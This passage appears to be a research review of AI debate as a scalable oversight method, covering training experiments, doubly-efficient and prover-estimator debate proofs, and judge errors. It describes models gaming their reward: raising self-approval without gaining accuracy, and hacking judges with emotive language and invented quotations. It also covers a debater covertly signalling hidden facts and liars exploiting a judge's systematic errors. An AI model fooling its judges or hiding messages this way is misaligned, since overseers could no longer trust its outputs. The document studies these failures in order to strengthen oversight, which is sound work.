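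Arcadia Alignment's null result is also inconclusive, because sampling noise could have hidden a small benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* offers some indirect support for training against an opponent, but its debaters defended assigned answers. A more decisive experiment would train the same proposer, under the same word limit, against each of three opponents: a frozen copy of its starting model, a learning critic with separate weights, and a learning critic that shares the proposer's weights.

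Until someone runs that experiment, a frozen critic is a reasonable choice for selecting among a few candidate answers, where the proposer cannot learn the patterns in its judgments. The Google DeepMind result is more relevant to long training runs, though little detail supports it.

### Other training runs, and tasks without an answer key

The danger debate is meant to address is easy to reproduce. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems, with no critic. Zhou suppressed the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning to make the problems hard for it. During training, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and three judges from different families unanimously accepted 55%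 of them.

Zhou found a much simpler fix than debate, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposer's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. Using this kind of check as the training reward kept false acceptances at zero.

The fix relies on a judge that can solve the problems, as this one could about 93% of the time when allowed to reason. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject every correct answer it can't find itself, including many that a stronger proposer could find. In the Google DeepMind experiment, where the judge solved two-thirds of the problems, such a rule could have kept the proposer near the judge's own level. A critic is more useful when the judge can follow an explanation but couldn't have produced the answer.

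The evidence is thin for tasks with no answer key. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained a model to write legal arguments that could withstand an opponent's attack, while a program verified both sides' citations. A control run used the same kind of training without the opponent. A judge model that was not told which run had produced each argument preferred the opponent-trained version 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties. After Kim strengthened the opponent, each version won 32 times.

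This null result is weak because, with 57 decided comparisons, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 36% to 62%. Kim also found a fault in the measure of how well arguments survived. The measure compared citations with those in a reference answer, but a competent opponent cites the authorities for the other side. The score therefore mostly counted how many of the expected authorities the model had cited, and opposed rewards can do little when the opponent's reply has almost no effect on the score.

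Other researchers have changed what the critic is rewarded for. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training on free-form tasks, the critic names one requirement that an output probably violates, such as the accuracy of a particular fact in a biography. An external validator checks only that requirement, and its ruling is used to train both the critic and the generator. The critic gains nothing from harsh language if the validator ignores it, but the method needs a validator that can determine whether the output meets the requirement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) drops the opposition between critic and generator. A judge rewards the critic for identifying a real weakness, for getting the generator to act on the criticism, and for improving the part it criticised. This removes the motive for spurious attacks, although the critic can still gain by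 misleading the judge about what counts as an improvement.

Opposed rewards can also fail in training even when the theory behind them is sound. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a newer protocol in which one player estimates the probability that the other's claims are true. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of reaching the honest equilibrium.

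For tasks without checkable answers, Kenton and colleagues propose training small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal errors that fool only the smaller judge but could miss errors that fool both, which Zhou's results suggest may be common. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, which was not used in training, accepted 77% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers after training, up from 57% before.

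## Doubly-efficient debate and what it proves

In the training experiments, players could write whatever persuaded the judge, and they often won by exploiting its weaknesses. Theorists instead write rules strict enough that the honest player provably wins, and then work out what has to be true for the proof to apply.

### The gap in the 2018 theory

The 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Alice is safe only if she knows the exact number of primes below a billion, and Bob needs the true half-counts to say which of hers is false. A computer can count the primes below a billion, but for the hardest problems the proof covers, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. An honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no language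 model can do. The proof doesn't show who would win between two models with realistic limits, and the liar might have the advantage.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this gap in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocols are doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of points on which the judge consults people doesn't grow with the length of the problem. The honest debater also wins more often than not against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

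The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate is a model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but having lawyers read the whole text for each training label would be too expensive.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult in a single step. Here it stands for human judgement. The program, M, is a set of instructions, possibly in plain language, that sends the oracle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw, whenever a step requires judgement. The right answer to a problem is defined as whatever M would output if people answered all of these questions.

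The debaters and the judge use the oracle differently. A debater uses what it learned in training to predict what people would say, and nothing forces it to report that prediction honestly. The judge asks actual people, so only its queries count towards the human effort required.

Black-box judgement is also the reason for having two debaters. Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check a very large computation with help from a single untrusted prover, but their proofs rewrite the computation as algebra, which is impossible when a step requires asking a person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems of this kind are false for computations that include a black box. Efficient checking becomes possible again when two provers compete.

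In the formal definition, Alice argues that the answer to a question x is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A protocol gives each of them an honest strategy and gives the judge a rule for deciding. Three quantities describe its cost:

- P_time, the time each honest strategy takes;
- V_time, the time the judge takes;
- q, the number of times the judge queries the oracle.

A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol must also meet two conditions, for some constants c and s with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0.

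- Completeness: if the right answer is yes and Alice plays honestly, the judge outputs yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the right answer is no and Bob plays honestly, the judge outputs yes with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The time limit applies only to the honest strategies, so both conditions must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computation. This is a precise version of the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Neither condition covers debates where both players are dishonest.

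### A small worked debate

Suppose a firm wants to know whether at least three of five customer letters complain about late delivery. The program gets a judgement on each letter, updates a running total after each one, and finally compares the total with three. That makes 11 steps, five of which are human judgements. People would say that only letters 1 and 3 complain, so the right answer is no, but Alice argues for yes.

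1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step alone, taking the earlier entries as given and asking for at most one human judgement. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

| Letter | What people would say | Alice's entry | Alice's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
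| 2 | No | No | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | No | 3 |

Bob points to Alice's judgement on letter 4. The judge has someone read that letter, and Bob wins. If Alice had recorded all five judgements correctly, she would have needed a false sum or the claim that two is at least three. A false conclusion always requires at least one step that doesn't follow from the entries before it.

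Bob has to name the right step. The running total of 3 after letter 4 is also false, but it follows from Alice's own entries, so he would lose by disputing it. If Alice were telling the truth, every step would pass, so Bob could not win.

With 1,000 letters, running the program would take 1,000 human judgements, but the debate would still take one. Each debater has to go through all 1,000 letters.

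The judge also reads very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits the judge reads when a computation is built from m two-input logic gates. The judge reads about log₂ m bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, one bit for the output Alice claimed and two for the gate's inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. They also proved that whenever debate can settle a problem efficiently, some version of it needs the judge to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. These results return to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, so they limit how much the judge must read but don't show that real debaters could play their part.

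### Cross-examination

A rule called cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020, lets the judge skip most of the transcript. It also lets the players and the judge question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. For a language model, removing the earlier messages from its context is enough to isolate the copies. A debater then has more trouble keeping a lie consistent, because each copy can't see what the others have said.

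Without cross-examination, the judge has to read everything the debaters write, so they need to write less. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* handles this case by repeatedly halving the program's steps, as in the prime-counting game. Alice states the contents of the program's memory at the halfway point, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after it. They repeat this on the half he picks until one step remains, which takes 11 rounds for the 2,001 steps needed to process 1,000 letters. Each round, the judge reads a full copy of the memory, which is short if the program keeps only a running total but long if it has to keep a long document.

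### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the second version of the model replaces each fixed answer with a probability, which can be read as the share of people who would say yes. This makes the program's output random too. The right answer is yes if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem doesn't cover programs whose probability of outputting 1 falls between these thresholds.

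Nobody can know these probabilities exactly, and errors too small to notice could add up over a long program. The theorem therefore requires M to be stable. M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here M^O means M run with the oracle O, and "sup" means the largest value over all inputs x or all queries z. If each judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final output changes by less than Kδ. A K proportional to the number of steps, T, is large enough for any program, but the theorem is useful only when K is much smaller.

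The paper contrasts an average with a test of whether the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people have settled opinions, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yes answers moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even result has about a 43% chance of changing, so K is at least 430. A majority vote is stable when most people agree, but when opinion is evenly split, K grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters.

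The protocol goes through the program one step at a time.

1. Alice states p̂, the probability that the next entry is 1 given the entries so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies so that neither number can depend on the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute p̂. The judge then puts the question to a sample of people. Bob wins if the share who say yes differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up. Otherwise Alice wins.
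5. If Bob never objects, the last entry is the verdict.

The second and third steps let two players who don't trust each other make a fair random choice. Suppose p̂ is 0.75, Alice picks 0.7, and Bob picks 0.6. The fractional part of their sum is 0.3, which is below p̂, so the entry is 1. If Bob could see Alice's number first, he could pick 0.2 and force the entry to be 0. Since he can't, the fractional part is uniformly random as long as at least one of them picks honestly.

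The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes one and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters read the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. Their ratings therefore measure how many people would call the study flawed, and those people may be wrong.

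The proof treats small and large errors separately. If all of Alice's estimates are nearly right, the debate amounts to running M with a slightly different oracle, and because M is stable, the result is within K/d (at most 1/150) of what it should be. If an estimate is far off, an honest Bob will almost certainly notice, because he has made his own estimate, and the judge's sample will almost certainly confirm the error. When Alice is right and plays honestly, she wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5.

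The theorem keeps the number of human judgements constant as the program gets longer, but that constant is very large. The judge's sample contains 192d² ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and the sample is about 20 million answers. The judge then has to distinguish 75% from 75.17%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers even with an efficient method. A more careful proof could probably loosen this tolerance. As the proof stands, the judge asks nobody if Bob never objects, but a disputed debate saves human effort only if running the program would take more than 20 million judgements.

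*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* provides a computer-checked version of the proof in Lean, covering the protocol's correctness and the number of queries each player makes. The Lean version uses different constants from the original and takes its random numbers from outside the debate.

### The theorems

In the table, S is the amount of memory M uses and l is the length of a query to the oracle. O(f) means at most a fixed multiple of f.

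| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgements, no cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | Always |
| Fixed judgements | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always |
| Varying judgements | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | With probability at least 3/5 |
| Fixed judgements, with a witness | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always |
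| Varying judgements, with a witness | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | With probability at least 3/5 |

Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict raises the 3/5 chance of a correct verdict, and about 130 independent repetitions would bring it to 99%. When judgements vary, the protocol saves queries on long programs only if K grows more slowly than √T, since otherwise K² grows at least as fast as T.

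The last two rows cover problems where people know how to check a solution but not how to find one. Alice writes a witness, which is a proposed solution together with the argument for it. The checking procedure takes the place of M, and the debate is about whether the witness passes it. In the caffeine example, the researcher would ask only whether caffeine helps. Alice would have to devise the plan, justify each part and carry it out, and Bob could dispute any step of the justification or the execution.

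This is the closest the theory comes to the proposer-and-critic format of the 2026 training experiments. But the time bounds assume the honest debater already has the witness, so they exclude the time needed to find it. If Alice can't find a good plan, she loses even when one exists. A verdict against her therefore shows only that her plan failed, and the answer may still be yes.

### What a language model system would have to satisfy

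A system built from language models would inherit these guarantees only if it met the following conditions.

1. There is a known procedure that would give the right answer if people checked every step, and it is short enough for a debater to write out in full.
2. The outcome doesn't depend on tiny differences in how people answer.
3. The judge is reliable on any single step.
4. The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
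5. The developer enforces the rules, including the use of separate copies, and the judge rules only on the disputed step.
6. Training brings the debaters close to optimal play.

The first condition excludes much of what people most want to supervise. A companion post to the paper, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers the objection that some AI computations can't be broken into steps that people can judge. In principle they can, because human judgement is also a computation, and standard assumptions imply that one kind of computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make debate impractical. If a model uses learned shortcuts to solve a problem in 10,000 steps, and the version people could check takes the square of that, Alice would have to write out 100 million steps. She could instead expand only the parts that Bob disputes,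 but this allows obfuscated arguments, because it's possible that neither debater knows which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for a broader class of problems.

The third condition concerns errors that people share. The model allows for disagreement, but it defines the right answer by what people would say. If most people misjudge a certain kind of step, an honest debater has to go along with the mistake to win. Language model judges have also struggled with single steps. In the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues' judge got wrong in 2024, the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw, which is all that the rules of doubly-efficient debate would have required of it.

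On the sixth condition, the theorems show that a computationally feasible winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. The rules do help by making honesty a winning strategy against every possible opponent. A debater therefore doesn't need to learn how its opponent plays before honesty becomes worthwhile. But Alice loses her incentive to be honest if Bob is poor at finding errors. For example, a lie succeeds half the time if he misses a false step half the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees (assurances that training doesn't overlook important strategies) among the things debate still needs.

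Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras intend the debate to continue after training, in deployment, without human judges. Users would trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. In their 2026 work, Kenton and colleagues kept only the proposer's first answer, which takes less compute but removes this last check.

Even a system that met every condition could have undesirable side effects. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied what else Alice can communicate while winning. She can shift each probability by up to 1/(16d) with almost no effect on the outcome, and by shifting them all in the same direction, she can signal a fact nobody asked about. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

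The amount she can reveal grows with the square of the shift and with the number of steps. For K = 1, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, so a debate would probably need millions of steps before she could reveal much. To prevent this, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average error over a window of recent steps. The window has to cover more than 256 steps to catch shifts that small, and the judge has to do more work to check it.

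### No implementation with language models

No published experiment appears to have run any of these protocols with language models. The slides from the 2024 conference presentation of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list experiments with language models as future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes the studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues as inspired by theoretical protocols. In those studies, nobody has to name a faulty step, and the judge doesn't limit its verdict to a single step.

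The 2026 mathematics experiments also differ from the theory in this way. Google DeepMind came closest with a test of numbered steps, but the test was unsuccessful and had no critic to point out a faulty step.

An experiment would be fairly easy to set up on problems with checkable steps. The critic would return only a step number, and the judge would see that step and the entries it relies on. This would prevent the critic from using the emotive language and invented quotations that swayed judges in the training runs. The proposer could still hide an error in a step too large to check, so the rules would also need to limit step size.

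### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proposed dropping Bob. They object that debate requires the two models to have opposing incentives and equal abilities, and at least one of them to be truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal abilities, since the liar may be far more powerful as long as the honest debater can carry out the procedure. The other two objections apply, because the theorems assume an honest player, which training would have to produce.

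Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover system with short proofs can verify every computation that consults a random oracle, even if the verifier can ask questions and the cheating prover has limited computing power. Intuitively, if the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. In a debate, Bob does this checking for the judge.

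Chen and colleagues avoid the barrier by restricting the problem, first to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Spot checks are enough for such computations, and the simplest version works as follows.

1. The prover writes down every question to the oracle and its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't alter the list later.
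2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the program outputs yes when run on those answers.
3. The verifier picks about 1/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier checks those answers with the oracle, which may mean asking people.

Suppose the question is whether at least 500 of 1,000 letters contain a complaint, and only 400 do. A lying prover has to falsify at least 100 answers, so 44 random checks catch it about 99% of the time. If 499 letters contain a complaint, the prover needs only one false answer, and 44 checks find it only about 4% of the time. The definition of robustness covers every input, so this program is robust only if close counts are ruled out in advance. With a competent Bob, a debate would take one check in either case.

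The second restriction is that the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a single random check is likely to expose a false one. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but no one knows how to encode human judgement this way, so this version is more relevant to checking a model's use of stored data.

| Protocol for fixed judgements | What it assumes | Cheaters it withstands | Queries to the oracle |
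|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest opponent | Any | O(1) |
| Single prover, no cryptography | ε-robust computation | Any | Õ(σd/ε) |
| Single prover, with cryptography | ε-robust computation | Those limited to polynomial time | O(1/ε) |
| Single prover, with cryptography | Low-degree oracle | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

In the second row, d is the number of layers of questions, where later layers depend on answers from earlier ones, σ sets the chance of error at about 2^(−σ), and Õ hides logarithmic factors. That version also needs many more rounds of interaction than the cryptographic ones. All three versions require the computation to be an explicit circuit, fixed in advance, and human judgement enters only through the oracle calls. A plan in plain language would first have to be translated into such a circuit.

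Requiring robustness gives up less than it seems to when the oracle is a group of people. Chen and colleagues argue that a result means little if a few human errors could overturn it, and that developers can add robustness by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. Stochastic debate needs its own stability condition for a similar reason. The single-prover model treats each answer as fixed, so its query counts aren't directly comparable with the 20 million above. Still, for tasks with a wide margin for error and a precise specification, random checks on one model may be easier, and they involve no critic that could hack the judge. Debate has the clearer advantage when one wrong step can change the answer and people agree on how to judge each step.

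## Hard-to-refute arguments, judge errors and newer protocols

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her whole argument. Recursive debate takes much less work because she expands only the claims that Bob disputes, but Bob has to know which claim to dispute before he has seen the steps that support it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges. They found remedies for several problems. Cross-examination, for example, stopped dishonest debaters from using an ambiguous term and settling on its meaning only after hearing the reply. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. *Debate update* describes this as a possible limit on debate and on related methods that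 break problems into parts.

A standard example of a hard-to-refute argument uses a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two primes. Alice, one of the two debaters, claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test, which doesn't look for factors, that she is wrong. She argues that a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, divides the numbers from 2 up to that root into 100 ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true and one is false. To find the false one, Bob, the other debater, would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

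Bob can only guess, so he picks the false range 1% of the time. If Alice then splits the chosen range into another 100, his chance of picking the range with the error both times falls to one in 10,000. Even with a single split, Bob would need 299 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the lie at least once. In the earlier notation, the judge always accepts a correct answer (a = 1) and accepts this wrong one 99% of the time (b = 0.99), so Alice's extra reward for being right is only 0.01.

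The judge can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. He would have nothing similar to show if his reason for doubting Alice were a pattern he learned in training and couldn't explain step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true without having to find the error.

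1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability p that the answer is yes. A random draw produces a yes with that probability. Alice gets a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether it makes the original claim true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
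4. Alice receives s(v − p), multiplied by a weight. Here s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and they return to step 2.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and this judgement replaces v.

With d levels of splitting, the starting reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1), and each later reward has ρ times the weight of the one before, up to 1 for the human judgement. The number ρ, explained below, measures how fragile Alice's arguments may be. For ρ = 4 and two levels, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The weights grow because a dishonest Bob can keep his estimates consistent for several rounds, and Alice's gain when he is caught has to outweigh her earlier losses.

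Suppose Alice makes the false claim about the prime. She splits her 100 ranges into ten groups of ten, then splits one group into single ranges. (A real case would need many more levels, but two are enough for the arithmetic.) Bob knows that one range contains a factor, but not which one.

| Claim | Bob's estimate that it is true | What the next stage shows on average | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
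| The number is prime | 0% | His estimates for the groups imply 0% | 0 |
| The chosen group contains no factor | 90% | His estimates for its ranges imply 90% | 0 |
| The chosen range contains no factor | 99% | The person agrees 99 times in 100 | 0 |

At the last stage, Alice can say that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 when the range has no factor and loses 0.99 when it has one, which averages to zero. She also misses the starting reward that a truthful answer would have earned her, so the lie that would have succeeded 99% of the time in ordinary recursive debate now earns her less than the truth.

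This works only because Alice can't locate the error either. If she could, she would always choose a true range and exploit Bob's ignorance. To address this, the proof lets Bob consult copies of Alice and use whatever she knows. He needs estimates that she can't tell apart from the truth on average, which is much easier than finding the truth.

### Stability and the theorem

Bob's defence, which loses him little reward, also works against some sound arguments. Suppose the number really is prime, and Bob gives the same estimates as before. An honest Alice earns nothing until the final judgement, which gives her 0.01. With ρ = 4, she would have earned 1/64, or about 0.016, by falsely agreeing with Bob at the start. The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this form from a flawed one, so it favours rejecting both.

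The theorem excludes such arguments by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If 100 subclaims must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. An argument from a majority of studies is far more stable. If two-thirds of studies say a drug works, a critic has to overturn a quarter of those studies to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

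The main theorem has two parts.

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a small tolerance.

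Together these requirements make correct answers Alice's best policy if Bob always plays a near-best response to whatever she does. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as leader. A second theorem is that she then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, if the first two requirements each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Only completeness needs stability, so an unstable argument can lose Alice a reward she deserved but can't help her win with a lie.

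### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It starts with uniform estimates for Bob and corrects systematic errors that Alice could detect until none remain. Each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can run this procedure. Training would have to find a similar Bob by other means.

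Even the limited Bob may be very large. For q subclaims per split and questions of length n, his size grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η². With ten subclaims, two levels, ρ = 4 and a target of 90% accuracy, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ × n operations, ignoring constant factors. Splitting claims into two or three parts at a time takes far less computation but needs more levels, which shrinks the reward for honesty.

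The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the payoff from a single debate can favour the wrong side. It assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly, and it doesn't stop Alice from passing hidden information through her choice of subclaims.

The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the others, whereas the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's probability on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, who found and corrected the error, joined the paper as authors. The theory is therefore newer and less settled than its 2025 date suggests.

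Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in this protocol on QuALITY questions, with larger models replacing the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In one published debate, its estimates were all close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn. Weak models are at least as good an explanation, since the theorem doesn't apply to a prover that can't split a claim sensibly. They also ran no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

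### Checking subclaims at random

Li and colleagues offer a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the process repeats until a person judges a single claim.

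Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a finding, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could have made her conclusion wrong, and his chance of finding it would have been as low as 2%, so he would object to the argument itself instead of checking a claim.

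The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Each subclaim gets a nonnegative weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Here each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ at every level.

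After d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and two levels, that probability is at least 1 in 16. Repeating the process 47 times gives a 95% chance of catching a liar at least once, whereas checking every branch would take 9,801 human judgements. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, whatever Bob does.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each individual question instead of on average, and the honest strategy works against every opponent, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. He also doesn't need to know anything about the subject. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could play his part. That would remove the critic's opportunity to hack the judge, which was a large part of the trouble in the mathematics experiments, though Alice could still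 hack the judge.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better on a given argument if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. With ρ = 4 at every split and two levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 15 judgements. With fewer, a liar can falsify a set of claims that the checker is unlikely to visit. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human query, which is consistent with this bound because the bound also counts the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, and he has to go through the whole argument in that protocol.

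The protocol therefore doesn't solve the prime example, because Alice loses whenever she relies on an argument of that kind, true or false. A long proof in which every step matters has to be checked another way, such as with a proof in Lean, which the prover-estimator paper suggests for mathematical subclaims.

### How little the judge has to read

Those results count the combined work of the debaters and the judge, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted only what the judge reads. In their model, the judge reads individual bits of the question and the transcript, and can use each bit to decide which to read next. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

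A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different places in total. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach them all, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n, or 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three.

The upper limit comes from having Bob point to one false step, as in the previous section. The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. If checking the debate takes a trillion logic gates, the paper's formula allows up to 43 queries. The difference hardly matters in practice, since 43 bits is still very little to read.

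Most of these 43 bits only give the location of the disputed step, so they also do not represent 43 human judgements. Deciding whether a study is flawed is much harder than checking a gate, and the paper does not settle how such questions would change the count.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it offers no protection against obfuscation. In the prime example, a Bob with unlimited computing power can factor the number and needs only one range checked, but a real Bob has to guess which one.

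### Errors that judges share

Like doubly-efficient debate, these protocols inherit any mistakes that people make in answering the simplest questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving separates the full procedure, in which people answer those questions, from the debate that lets a judge skip most of it. Better debate protocols alone can't fix errors in the full procedure. One approach is to assume that people are wrong on at most some fraction ε of questions, but Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone would choose ε.

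Random errors by the judge are manageable. If a person misjudges 1% of simple claims at random, an honest Alice has a 38% chance of losing at least one of the 47 repetitions above, so a single loss can't be treated as proof of dishonesty. But a liar loses at least about 6% of debates, so enough repetitions would separate the two.

Systematic errors are worse because a debater can seek them out. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Their argument assumes that jurors don't all share the same bias, since a majority vote would preserve a shared one. They also consider it crucial that judges be reliable on every claim a debater could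 steer towards, not just accurate on average.

Suppose a judge is consistently wrong on 5% of simple claims, and a liar can arrange an argument in 60 ways, each with an independent 5% chance of ending on one of those claims. At least one arrangement will work about 95% of the time, so a liar who knows the judge's weaknesses will nearly always win even though the judge is rarely wrong.

| Jury | Simple claims the majority gets wrong | Chance that one of 60 arrangements works |
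|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 95% |
| Three judges with the same weaknesses | 5% | 95% |
| Three judges with unrelated weaknesses | 0.7% | 35% |

Even when weaknesses are unrelated, the liar still has a fair chance, and a larger jury can do worse on claims that most people misjudge. If 60% of people get a claim wrong, a random jury of 11 reaches the right verdict about 25% of the time and a jury of 101 about 2% of the time.

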